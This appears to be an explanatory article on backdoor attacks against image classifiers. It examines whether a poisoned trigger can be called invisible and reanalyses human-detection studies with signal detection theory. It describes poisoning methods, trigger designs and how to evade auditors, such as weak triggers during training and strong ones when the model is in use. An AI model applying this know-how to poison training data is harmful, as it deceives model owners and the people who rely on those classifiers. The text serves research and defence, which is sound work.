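# Can a backdoor trigger in an image be certified as invisible?

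## Backdoor triggers in images and who might notice them

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier, or with its training images, so that a particular signal in an image, called the trigger, makes the classifier give a wrong answer the attacker chose. The classifier works as its owner expects on images without the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker, a tint or a slight warp in the picture. Since 2017, much research has tried to make triggers harder to see, and many papers call the result invisible. Whether anyone could certify that claim depends on how the trigger changes the image and who is in a position to look.

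### How a backdoor gets in

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes an image as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "speed limit" and "warning". The class with the highest probability is the answer. To set the parameters, developers assemble a training set of images, each labelled with its correct class. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Finally, the developers check accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images that they kept out of training.

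A classifier isn't told which features of a stop sign matter, so it can learn to use any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss. This makes backdoors possible. If some training images carry a small yellow square, and all of those are labeled "speed limit", then the square predicts the label perfectly and the classifier comes to rely on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this with photographs of American traffic signs. Their detector took more than 90% of stop signs with the square for speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labeled it "speed limit" with 95% confidence. The usual check before deployment, testing on a validation set without triggers, cannot expose the backdoor because only triggers activate it. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, the backdoor raised the error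 on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered images to a training set that somebody else will use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered an insider on a data-collection team who knows nothing about the model. They found that about 50 altered images among some 600,000 were enough for their attack on face recognition to work more than 90% of the time. An attacker can also train the model and then hand it over. This is a realistic worry because many developers start from other people's models. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. A third method is to edit a model's parameters after training. The survey by Abbasi,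 Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, includes attacks that flip only a single bit in the stored model.

The way an attacker inserts a backdoor affects when anyone could see its trigger. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks. Five only poison the training data, four also control the training process, and one, DFBA, changes an already trained model without using any data. With DFBA, no poisoned image exists until the attacker sends one to the model in use.

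### The trigger as a function

Papers in this field usually write the original image as x and treat the trigger as a function T, which turns x into the poisoned image T(x). For a classifier f, a correct class y and a target class t that the attacker has picked, a working backdoor satisfies two conditions:

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t

The target class can differ between images. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) also describes a version in which the model assigns each triggered image to the class after its true one on the list. Any claim that a trigger is invisible is about the triggered image T(x), viewed either beside the original x or on its own.

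The first condition gives the accuracy on clean images, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The second gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Definitions of the success rate differ in a way that can mislead. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only images that did not belong to the target class in the first place:

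attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Abbasi and colleagues leave out the condition after the bar. With ten classes of equal size, a model with no backdoor could then score close to 10%, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. Chen and colleagues were stricter in another respect and accepted a prediction only when the model's confidence exceeded 0.85.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training images divided by the size of the whole training set. The lower the rate, the rarer the images an auditor has to find. Papers also differ in how they calculate this rate. Dunnett and colleagues divide by the number of clean images, so ten poisoned images in every hundred give a rate of 11.1% instead of 10%. Turner and colleagues give the poisoned share of the target class alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training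 images in ten classes, poisoning 6% of one class means poisoning 0.6% of the whole training set.

A trigger can also be too faint for the model to learn. When Tajalli and colleagues ran BppAttack on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easy classes, the attack succeeded 73.6% of the time with 5% of the training images poisoned, but only 1.02% of the time with 0.3% poisoned. In the second case the images may well look untouched, but the backdoor hardly works. Evidence that a trigger is invisible therefore needs to be reported with the success rate of the same trigger at the same strength.

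### The main families of trigger

The oldest kind of trigger is a small patch, where T overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. The patches in *BadNets* ranged from a single bright pixel in the corner of a digit to the yellow square on the stop sign. Most patches are visible, but a passer-by who notices a Post-it note on a road sign has no particular reason to connect it with machine learning.

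Chen and colleagues spread the change out by blending a second picture into the first. Their best-known example is a Hello Kitty cartoon laid over photographs of faces. If k is the second picture, then

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the cartoon in the mixture. At 1 only the cartoon remains, and at low values it fades to a ghost. This family has an explicit dial for visibility.

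Other attacks lay faint noise over the whole image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, by Li, Li and colleagues, a neural network computes different noise for every image. Finding one poisoned image therefore doesn't tell an inspector what to look for in the next, as it would if the trigger were a patch or a cartoon.

WaNet shifts the image's existing pixels by small, smoothly varying distances, without adding anything to the picture. The effect is like slightly stretching a photograph printed on rubber. Nguyen and Tran chose warping because they believe people are excellent at spotting things that don't belong in a scene but poor at recognising small geometric distortions.

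*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces an image's colour depth, the number of shades available. An ordinary digital photograph has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, and the attack's default setting leaves 32. The attack then uses dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that smooth areas do not turn patchy.

The last type of trigger is a filter that recolours the entire image. *BEAGLE* (2023) includes attacks whose trigger is an Instagram filter such as Nashville or Gotham, and the trigger in *Color Backdoor* (2023) is a uniform colour shift across all pixels. A filter can change every pixel substantially and still leave the picture looking ordinary, because people often filter their photographs. The same change may be obvious beside the original, so "invisible" can mean that the image looks ordinary on its own or that it looks the same as the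 original.

### Two occasions to look

Someone could notice a trigger while auditing the training data before training begins, or later, while inspecting images sent to the finished model. The auditor has each image and its label, along with thousands of other images for comparison, but not normally the unaltered original. The inspector has the image and perhaps the model's answer.

If the attacker has poisoned a data set that the victim holds, the victim can look for the trigger both in the training images and in the inputs the model receives after deployment. A customer who buys a finished model may never see its training images, and in that case can check only the inputs. DFBA leaves nothing in the training data to audit.

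The trigger may also look different in training and in use. Chen and colleagues found that a stronger blend works better, so an attacker has reason to use a weak one in the training data, where an auditor might look, and a strong one later. In one test, they blended a pair of purple sunglasses into 57 training photographs at α = 0.2, which made the glasses hard to see. They then set off the backdoor with ordinary opaque sunglasses (α = 1) and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Turner and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with a small, faint pattern in the corners that changed pixel values by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Whenever the faint pattern worked on more than 20% of test images, using the full-strength, plainly visible pattern instead raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

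For Narcissus, an attack with a computed noise-like trigger, Tajalli and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the largest change to any pixel is about 6% of the full brightness range in training and about 19% in use. WaNet, by contrast, applies one fixed warp at both stages. For an attack like Narcissus, "the poisoned image" can mean two different pictures, and a test in which people saw only the fainter one doesn't show whether a guard or a content moderator would notice the other.

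### When the label gives the image away

An auditor looks at labels as well as images. In wrong-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images from various classes and relabels them all as the target class, so a photograph of a truck might be labeled "bird". Even an invisible trigger would not hide this mismatch between image and label.

Turner and colleagues showed that an auditor can find poisoned images with little effort by looking for labels that don't match their images. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss, which in effect measures how badly each label fits its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, while a random draw of 300 would contain 0.6 on average. The trigger in this experiment was a visible corner pattern, but the ranking depended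 on the labels, so it should work about as well against a trigger that no one can see.

In correct-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so the birds with the trigger really are birds and there is no wrong label for anyone to notice. But a classifier can recognise a bird without the trigger, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate on only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the images before adding the trigger, which made the birds harder for a model to recognise but still recognisable to a person. With 75 distorted images and a fully visible trigger, the attack passed 50% on half of the classes. With a less visible trigger, 75 images were no longer enough in the class they tested, but 300 were.

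Keeping the labels correct therefore requires distorting the image. The training image then has two changes, the distortion and the trigger, and a claim that it looks unaltered has to cover both.

According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), correct-label attacks also generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022) reports an exception, a correct-label attack that alters 0.05% of the training data or less. However, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Tajalli and colleagues measured a success rate for Narcissus of 98.9% on CIFAR-10, but only 33.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 13.6% on Imagenette.

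### What is at stake in the claim

Chen and colleagues give two practical reasons for an attacker to want a trigger that nobody notices. An auditor is less likely to throw out the poisoned images, and rival attackers who do not know the trigger cannot use the backdoor themselves. Wang and colleagues add that a defender who has collected a set of poisoned images with a noticeable trigger can work out what the trigger is without much difficulty.

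Where a defender should put effort depends on whether people can see the trigger. Having someone look through the few hundred most suspicious training images, or a sample of those arriving at the model, is inexpensive and may well catch a visible trigger. If the trigger is invisible, the same review creates a false sense of safety, and the money should go to software instead. The inventors' own claims are a poor basis for this decision. In 2021, Nguyen and Tran described their warping trigger as "imperceptible by even sharp-eyed people". A year later, Wang and colleagues, who were presenting a competing trigger, wrote that the warping effects were "still perceptible".

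## What "invisible" can mean

The two verdicts on WaNet contradict each other only if "invisible" means the same thing in both. A warped photograph can look ordinary among other photographs and still differ noticeably from its original when the two are side by side. Researchers use "invisible", "imperceptible" and "stealthy" both for images that look ordinary and for images that viewers can't tell apart from their originals, and occasionally for the much stronger idea that nobody could find the trigger by any means.

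### Four claims

Someone who calls a trigger invisible could be making any of these claims:

1. The fidelity claim: an observer who sees the original x and the poisoned image T(x) together cannot tell them apart.
2. The naturalness claim: an observer who sees T(x) without x finds nothing suspicious about it.
3. The chance claim: a particular observer, under stated conditions, does no better than guessing at telling poisoned images from clean ones.
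4. The absolute claim: no observer and no instrument can tell T(x) from x under any conditions.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separated fidelity from naturalness for a related attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model that has no backdoor. For an "indistinguishable perturbation", the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no human can detect. They preferred the word "indistinguishable" because it emphasises the comparison with a starting point. For a "non-suspicious input", the attacker may supply any image that looks real to a person. Attackers often don't need fidelity. One of the paper's examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video to get past a copyright filter. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, as long as they can watch the fight.

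Only the chance claim names an observer and a set of conditions, which is what makes it testable. Suppose the observer looks at images one at a time and flags those that seem altered. The claim holds if the observer flags poisoned and clean images equally often:

Pr[ flag | T(x) ] = Pr[ flag | x ]

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate. If the observer instead sees both images and has to pick the altered one, guessing gives 50% correct. The absolute claim is that the equation holds for every observer, every instrument and every way of looking.

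Even for an observer who lacks the original, the naturalness claim and the chance claim are different, and either can hold without the other. An observer who knows that the attacker uses the Gotham filter might pick out every filtered photograph and still find nothing odd about any of them. The chance claim can hold without the naturalness claim when the clean images already look strange. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) asked computer science students to inspect images from 20 published attacks, half of them backdoors. Without other images for comparison, the students flagged as suspicious 48.8% of the clean images from MNIST-M, a data set of handwritten digits on coloured photographic backgrounds. A trigger that left this figure unchanged would satisfy the chance claim, even though about half of the poisoned images would look suspicious.

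### What the inspector can compare with

Liu and colleagues distinguish between inspectors who have the original image, those who have only other clean images from the same source, and those who have neither. To reproduce these conditions, they showed participants either pairs of images, single images after three clean examples from the same data set, or single images with no examples. They use "invisibility" only when the inspector has the original. In the other two cases they use "visual benignness", meaning that the image matches the inspector's idea of what normal images look like. That idea changes once the inspector has seen clean examples from the data set.

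The owner of a data set is most likely to have the original images. Someone who has downloaded a public data set from an unofficial site may also be able to get a clean copy and compare the two. An auditor of newly collected images has, at best, other images from the same source. Some of those may be poisoned too, so the auditor is worse off than the participants in the study. Someone who downloads a finished model and tries it on a few pictures may have nothing to compare them with.

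An inspector who has none of the original images may still be able to use other clean images to find a trigger that nobody could see in any one picture. If an attacker has added the same faint pattern to thousands of photographs, the inspector could average the suspect images and subtract the average of a large clean set. The scenery would tend to cancel out, leaving the pattern. This would work much less well for noise that differs from image to image.

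### Five hard cases

A strong but attractive colour filter fails the fidelity claim but can pass the naturalness claim. In the study by Liu and colleagues, almost everyone noticed an Instagram filter when the original was shown beside the filtered image, but participants flagged the filtered image in only about a third of responses when they saw it alone. Whether the chance claim holds therefore depends on whether the inspector can see the original.

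A faint trigger may disappear in a photograph of gravel and stand out against a plain blue sky. Liu and colleagues found noise-based attacks very noticeable on clean backgrounds such as a sky or a white wall. The attack in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) measures how much detail an image contains and adjusts the strength of the trigger's texture accordingly. Invisibility therefore depends on the image as well as on T, so anyone claiming that T is invisible has to state which images the claim covers and whether it holds for each of them or only on average.

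Enlarging an image changes an observer's chance of seeing the trigger without changing the trigger itself. On a monitor with 96 pixels to the inch, a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 8 millimetres wide, and few people could inspect it properly at that size. Liu and colleagues showed such images at four times their original size. Raising the contrast can have a similar effect. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) hides text in the last binary digit of an image's colour values, so that a 142 might become a 143. People can't see a change that small. But if the brightness of a patch of sky spans only ten levels, and an inspector stretches them to fill the range from 0 to 255, a single step becomes about 25, which may be enough to see. The inspector can do this in any image editor, without the original image.

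An image with an unseen trigger can still have an obviously wrong label, and an auditor may discard it for that reason without suspecting a trigger. The wrong label doesn't make any of the four claims false, because they are all about the image. Turner and colleagues treat correct-looking labels as a separate property, which they call label-consistency. A test in which people see images without labels can support a claim about the trigger, but it doesn't show that the poisoned data would pass an audit.

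In the last case, the trigger is an ordinary object already in the scene. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public photo collections for objects that often appear alongside others and turned them into triggers by changing only the labels. In their example, relabelling photographs of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" makes the pencil the trigger. *FlowHijack* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots, using an upside-down cup in a kitchen or an open drawer in a desk as the trigger.

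The naturalness claim holds for the pencil because, although everyone can see it, nobody has a reason to be suspicious of it. The fidelity claim doesn't apply, because the photograph has no unaltered original. Observers who don't know about the pencil can only guess which photographs contain the trigger, but once told, they can sort them almost perfectly. The conditions of any test should therefore include what the observer knows about the trigger.

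### The argument against absolute invisibility

The absolute claim is false for every image that an attacker has edited to set off a backdoor. The argument has three premises.

In a working backdoor, f(T(x)) differs from f(x). A classifier with fixed parameters always gives the same answer for the same input, so the model must be responding to some difference between T(x) and x. A smaller difference is also harder to learn. When Li and colleagues hid 200 characters of text in each image, the model needed 300 passes through the training data to learn the trigger, compared with 11 when they hid 600 characters.

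That difference exists in the pixels, because the classifier receives nothing else. BppAttack leaves one of the faintest traces among the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compared. It still changes colour values by about 2 steps on average and 5 at most, on the scale from 0 to 255, according to their figures for CIFAR-100. WaNet's warp leaves a picture of uniform grey unchanged, so the trigger is undetectable there but also has no effect on the classifier.

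Anyone who has the original image x can subtract it from T(x) and find the difference. An inspector with an exact copy of x who flags any image that differs from it at any pixel will catch every poisoned image and never flag a clean one. The chance claim therefore fails for this inspector, and the absolute claim fails with it. The 2019 paper by Li and colleagues prints such a difference image, with the hidden changes highlighted. Someone with access to the compromised model could tell x and T(x) apart without subtraction, because the model gives different answers for them.

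One objection is that some triggers involve no edit. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* explicitly allows for this. The attacker changes only training labels, and if a later image already has the trigger feature, then T(x) = x and the difference between the two is zero everywhere. The first premise does not apply to such an image, because the model misclassifies it unedited and f(x) = y is false.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) take the objection further in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto training photographs of cats. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model's answer towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data. They define a feature as a function that outputs 1 or 0 for each image, such as whether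 it contains cat ears. Every backdoor then corresponds to a feature that outputs 1 only when the trigger is present. So a perfect detector exists in principle, even for a hat, but a defender has to know which feature to look for. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes the trigger from the other hats, backgrounds and objects that a model might rely on.

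The practical objection is that inspectors rarely have the original image. A content moderator, for example, has no untouched copy of a photograph that a stranger has just uploaded. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a person in disguise, whose bare face is a meaningful starting point only if the defender saw it beforehand. The failure of the absolute claim is therefore little help to inspectors who lack the original.

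Sometimes it isn't clear which image counts as the original. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who enlarge a small training set with pictures from an image generator. The attack inserts the trigger while the generator is producing the picture. An inspector could compare the result with the photograph the generator started from, or with the picture it would have produced without interference, and would find different changes in each case. Subtraction also picks up harmless changes, such as those made by saving a photograph again as a JPEG, so a difference proves that the image has changed but not that it contains a trigger.

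These objections show that the argument may be of little help in practice, but the absolute claim still fails for edited images. They also explain why the answer varies between inspectors. Whether a trigger is invisible depends on the image, the observer and the viewing conditions, including what the observer has for comparison, what they know about the trigger and what they are allowed to do to the image. A claim of invisibility is incomplete without these details.

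### How attack papers have defined it

Early papers mostly used "invisible" to mean fidelity. Li and colleagues, who use noise triggers that differ from image to image, credit Chen and colleagues with the idea that a poisoned image should be indistinguishable from its benign counterpart. Li and colleagues themselves define an invisible attack circularly, as one whose trigger is invisible.

The 2019 paper on hidden text had already offered "two novel definitions of invisibility for human perception", both of them scores of the difference between two images. PASS lines up the images and compares their brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to each of them. Defined this way, invisibility is a matter of degree, and in the paper's experiments it declined as the hidden text grew longer. But these scores only predict what people would notice, and they can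 be computed without anyone looking at the images.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* uses a simpler measure. When the attacker does edit an image, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes must not exceed a limit λ:

‖T(x) − x‖₂ ≤ λ

The attacker chooses λ. The formula limits the size of the change but doesn't show whether people can see a change of that size.

Others recognised that an image can look natural without resembling its original. *Color Backdoor* divides inconspicuous triggers into "invisible" ones, which keep the pixels close to the original, and "natural" ones, which only have to look natural to human eyes. But it enforces naturalness with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which all measure the poisoned image's fidelity to its original, so it could reject an attractive filter that no one would question. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic,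 Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, instead used visible triggers that suit the content of the picture.

Some definitions have nothing to do with how the image looks. Khaddaj and colleagues use "imperceptibility" to mean that the poisoned training data do not noticeably change the model's performance on clean inputs. By this standard, the plainly visible patches on the handwritten digits in *BadNets* were imperceptible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves a formal kind of undetectability, but for the model rather than the image.

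More recent papers haven't settled on one meaning either. *IU* (2026) concludes that its attack can produce visually imperceptible triggers, which score between 26 and 34 decibels on PSNR, where a higher number means a closer match to the original. But it also calls the trigger at 28 decibels "minimally visible", and reports that the attack succeeds less often at 32 and 34, where the trigger is harder to see. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) states that people can generally perceive a change once LPIPS exceeds 0.5. *BadNets* patches are easy to see but score below 0.11 in the paper's own measurements, so a threshold of 0.5 would count them as invisible.

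Tajalli and colleagues define latent stealthiness as the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one under all relevant inspections. They treat it as an ideal that nobody can observe, because no finite set of scores, visual checks or defences covers every possible way of detecting a backdoor. One successful detection is enough to refute a claim of latent stealthiness, but no set of results can establish it. They instead measure the footprints that a backdoor leaves in the image, in the model's internal features and in its parameters. They also decline to define stealthiness as getting past existing defences, because defences are incomplete and keep changing.

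## How noticeable a trigger is to people

To test whether people can tell poisoned images from clean ones better than chance, researchers show them both kinds and ask which are which. They usually report the share of wrong answers, called the fooling rate, and treat a high rate as evidence that the trigger is hard to see. But the fooling rate also depends on how readily people call an image suspicious.

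### Ability and willingness to accuse

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, asked three computer-vision experts to find the 30 poisoned items in a set of 60. The items were lists of a bird's attributes, such as beak length and wing colour, so this wasn't a test of image triggers, but it shows the problem unusually clearly. The published scores are enough to work out how often each expert flagged poisoned and clean items:

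| Expert | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 30% | 48% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% | 48% |

None of the experts could tell poisoned items from clean ones. Yet the fooling rate on poisoned items alone would be 0% for the first expert, who flagged 59 of the 60 items, and 97% for the third, who flagged three. So the same trigger would look obvious or almost invisible depending on which expert the researchers asked. Lai and colleagues summarise the results with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are poisoned. This score has the same fault. It is 0.674 for the first expert and 0.061 for the third. In three runs of the same task, the AI model GPT-4 Vision flagged every clean item and still scored above 0.6.

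Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates an observer's ability to detect poisoned images from their willingness to flag them. It assumes that the observer's impression of how suspicious each image is can be treated as a number. For clean images, these numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For poisoned images, they follow the same curve shifted upwards by d′ ("d prime"), the observer's sensitivity. The observer flags an image when the number exceeds a threshold c, which is lower for more suspicious observers.

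Write Φ(x) for the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then

H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c)

If z is the inverse of Φ, so that it turns a rate back into a position on the curve, then z(H) = d′ − c and z(F) = −c. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of zero means that the observer flags poisoned and clean images equally often, which is the chance claim. The experts in the table have very different thresholds, but the two for whom the formula gives a finite value both come out slightly below zero. (The first expert's perfect detection rate would make d′ infinite, which is why researchers usually adjust rates of exactly 0% or 100% before using the formula.)

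The same number predicts how the observer would do in a two-alternative forced choice, with one poisoned and one clean image. The observer picks whichever looks more suspicious. The difference between the two impressions has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the variances of the two curves add up, and the observer is right whenever that difference is positive. The expected share of correct answers is therefore

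Φ(d′/√2)

No threshold appears in this formula, because the observer has to accuse exactly one of the two images.

### WaNet's figures, worked through

Nguyen and Tran picked 25 images at random from a German data set of traffic signs, made a warped copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. Forty people learned how the attack works and what its traces look like, then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. The researchers repeated this for four older attacks and collected 2,000 answers for each.

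The testers missed 38.6% of the warped images and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean ones. If they had been unable to see the warp, they would have flagged 17.4% of the warped images too and missed 82.6%. Nguyen and Tran instead compare the 38.6% with the 50% expected of random selection and comment that it is not far off, but that comparison would be right for testers who flag half of all images.

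In terms of signal detection, H is 1 − 0.386 = 0.614 and F is 0.174. Then

d′ = z(0.614) − z(0.174) ≈ 0.29 + 0.94 = 1.23

and the predicted forced-choice accuracy is Φ(1.23/√2) ≈ 81%. That is well above the 50% that guessing would give, and also above the 75% that researchers in image coding use to define a just noticeable difference. The paper's conclusion, however, calls the images "undetectable by humans".

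With the same eyesight, a tester's raw miss rate can vary widely depending on how readily they flag images. A tester with a d′ of 1.23 who flagged only 5% of clean images would miss 66% of the warped ones, but would miss only 11% if they flagged half of the clean images. The paper also averages the errors on both kinds of image, which gives 28.0%. This average is less sensitive to the tester's threshold but still varies with it. For this d′, it is about 27% at the best possible threshold and 50% for a tester who never flags anything.

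The figure of 1.23 assumes, among other things, that the two bell curves are equally wide. Poisoned images may well vary more than clean ones, because a warp that bends the rim of one sign may be barely visible on another. The two warped images that testers caught most often were a round sign that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved right edge. If the widths differ, the value of d′ changes with the threshold, and a single pair of rates can't show by how much. Researchers would need to ask people how confident they are in each answer, which gives a pair of rates for every level of confidence.

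The calculation also pools 40 people, which probably makes them look worse than they were. Suppose two testers both have a d′ of 2. The cautious one flags 2% of clean and 50% of poisoned images, while the suspicious one flags 50% and 98%. Their average rates are 26% and 74%, which give a d′ of 1.28. If the WaNet testers differed in caution as much as the three experts did, a typical tester could see the warp better than a d′ of 1.23 suggests. Pooling the images also hides whether the warp was slightly visible on every sign or obvious on a few and invisible on the rest.

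People who can see a trigger in a test like this can still be poor at screening images for it. Suppose 100 images in a stream of 10,000 carry the WaNet trigger. Inspectors who performed like these testers would flag about 61 of those 100, along with some 1,720 clean images. Half of the images in the test were poisoned, and inspectors who rarely see a poisoned image in practice may also become less willing to flag anything.

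### Three triggers close to chance

Wang and colleagues ran the same test on BppAttack and again on WaNet, using 25 traffic signs and 40 trained people. For BppAttack, the testers misjudged 50.7% of the poisoned images and 48.1% of the clean ones. This gives a d′ of 0.03 and a forced-choice accuracy of 51%, which supports the chance claim for these observers and these signs. They detected WaNet less well than the original testers had, with a d′ of 0.98 and an accuracy of 76%. The gap between the two WaNet results shows how much the choice of people and pictures matters.

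The BppAttack paper also states that its attack is 1.60 times better than the best earlier attacks at getting past human inspection. This appears to be the ratio of two overall fooling rates, 49.4% for BppAttack and 30.9% for WaNet. The WaNet figure looks like an error, since its two published rates average 31.9%, which would make the ratio 1.55. More importantly, the ratio has no clear meaning. Guessing gives an overall fooling rate of 50% in this design, so even an invisible trigger could not have scored much more than 1.6 times as high as WaNet.

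Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*. Their attack, INACTIVE, targets models that learn from unlabelled images and that other developers then use to build classifiers. For each of eight kinds of attack, five trained participants judged 50 original and 50 poisoned images. INACTIVE's overall fooling rate was 49.5%, and its rates on poisoned and clean images (50.6% and 48.4%) give a d′ of about 0.03. However, Zhang and colleagues concede that people can detect subtle traces such as slight changes of colour. Five people judging 50 poisoned images make 250 answers, so the rate on poisoned images should be a multiple of 0.4%. The reported 50.6% isn't, which leaves some doubt about how many answers the main result is based on.

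The same participants were much better at spotting the noise that differs from image to image, although the title of the paper that introduced it includes the word "invisible". They caught 75.2% of the images with this noise and wrongly flagged 26.4% of the originals. The d′ is 1.31, so they could see this trigger about as well as the first group of testers could see WaNet.

Xiang and colleagues tested whether people could spot poisoned images made with InvLBA, their attack on pictures from an image generator. For each data set, they prepared 200 groups of one poisoned and four clean images. They briefed 20 participants on typical triggers, and the participants then had to pick the poisoned image in each group. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. Participants were fooled 80.78% of the time on small CIFAR-10 photographs, 80.43% on a selection from ImageNet and 79.45% on pictures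 of cars.

The researchers call these rates statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though they give no margin of error. The decimals fit 4,000 answers per data set, which means that every participant judged every group. With that many answers, guessing would usually give a rate within about 1.2 points of 80%, and all three rates are in that range. This is good evidence that participants did no better than chance, and because they had to choose, caution can't explain the result. The result may not apply to ordinary photographs. Xiang and colleagues argue that generated images contain unavoidable flaws that make a trigger harder to identify.

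### Why the rates do not compare across papers

The reviewers of the study by Tajalli and colleagues describe backdoor stealthiness as "widely used but inconsistently quantified", and the human tests are a good example. Someone who read only the fooling rates might conclude that InvLBA is far harder to see than BppAttack:

| Trigger and test | Task | Observers | Fooling rate when guessing | Reported fooling rate | d′ | Forced-choice accuracy, two images |
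|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, Nguyen and Tran | Judge single images | 40 | 50% | 28.0% | 1.23 | 81% |
| WaNet, Wang and colleagues | Judge single images | 40 | 50% | 30.9% | 0.98 | 76% |
| BppAttack, Wang and colleagues | Judge single images | 40 | 50% | 49.4% | 0.03 | 51% |
| INACTIVE, Zhang and colleagues | Judge single images | 5 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.03 | 51% |
| InvLBA, Xiang and colleagues | Pick one of five | 20 | 80% | 80.2% | about 0 | about 50% |

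The last two columns follow from the published rates by the formulas above. They show no real difference between the three newer triggers. The gap between 49% and 80% comes from the task, although Xiang and colleagues describe their test as following WaNet's protocol. To succeed in their version, an observer must find the poisoned image more suspicious than all four clean ones. The probability of that is

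∫ Φ(x)⁴ φ(x − d′) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For a d′ of 1.23 it comes to about 57%. The same people looking at the same warped signs would therefore have had a fooling rate of 43% with five images to choose from, 19% with two, and 28% in the test they actually took.

Even the chance level can be hard to establish. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests faint noise that protects photographs from being used to adapt an image generator. The noise isn't a backdoor trigger, but observers are asked the same question. Twenty-six volunteers saw pairs of faces and said whether the first was altered, the second was altered, or both were the same. In one condition they were right 35% of the time, which the paper equates with chance because there were three possible answers.

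One image in each pair was always altered, so "both the same" was never correct, and volunteers who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero. A score of 35% could come from guessing evenly among the three answers, or from seeing the noise in about a third of the pairs and answering "both the same" for the rest. With stronger noise, volunteers were right 60.8% of the time. Guessing would score at most 50% on average, so the stronger noise was visible, at least in some pairs.

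Converting the results to d′ accounts for differences in thresholds and chance levels, but the observers still differed in what they knew and what they could compare. Participants in all four backdoor studies were told about triggers beforehand, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for would probably do worse. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues caught 87.2% of images with the Instagram filter Kelvin, while those in the study by Liu and colleagues caught about a third of single filtered images.

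The tests on single images also showed people the originals, because each set contained both the warped signs and the signs they came from, without labels. A tester who noticed a pair could compare the two signs, knowing that one was altered. Neither the fidelity claim nor the naturalness claim covers this situation. If people judged the sets for several attacks in a row, they may also have learned to recognise the 25 originals, which would have made the later attacks easier to spot.

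The tests also used different kinds of pictures. Two of the papers used traffic signs, whose regular outlines make a warp easier to see, and the models in those papers take the signs at only 32 by 32 pixels. Zhang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, which have far more detail. In describing their tests, none of the four teams says how large the images were on the screen or how long people could look at them, both of which affect what people can see.

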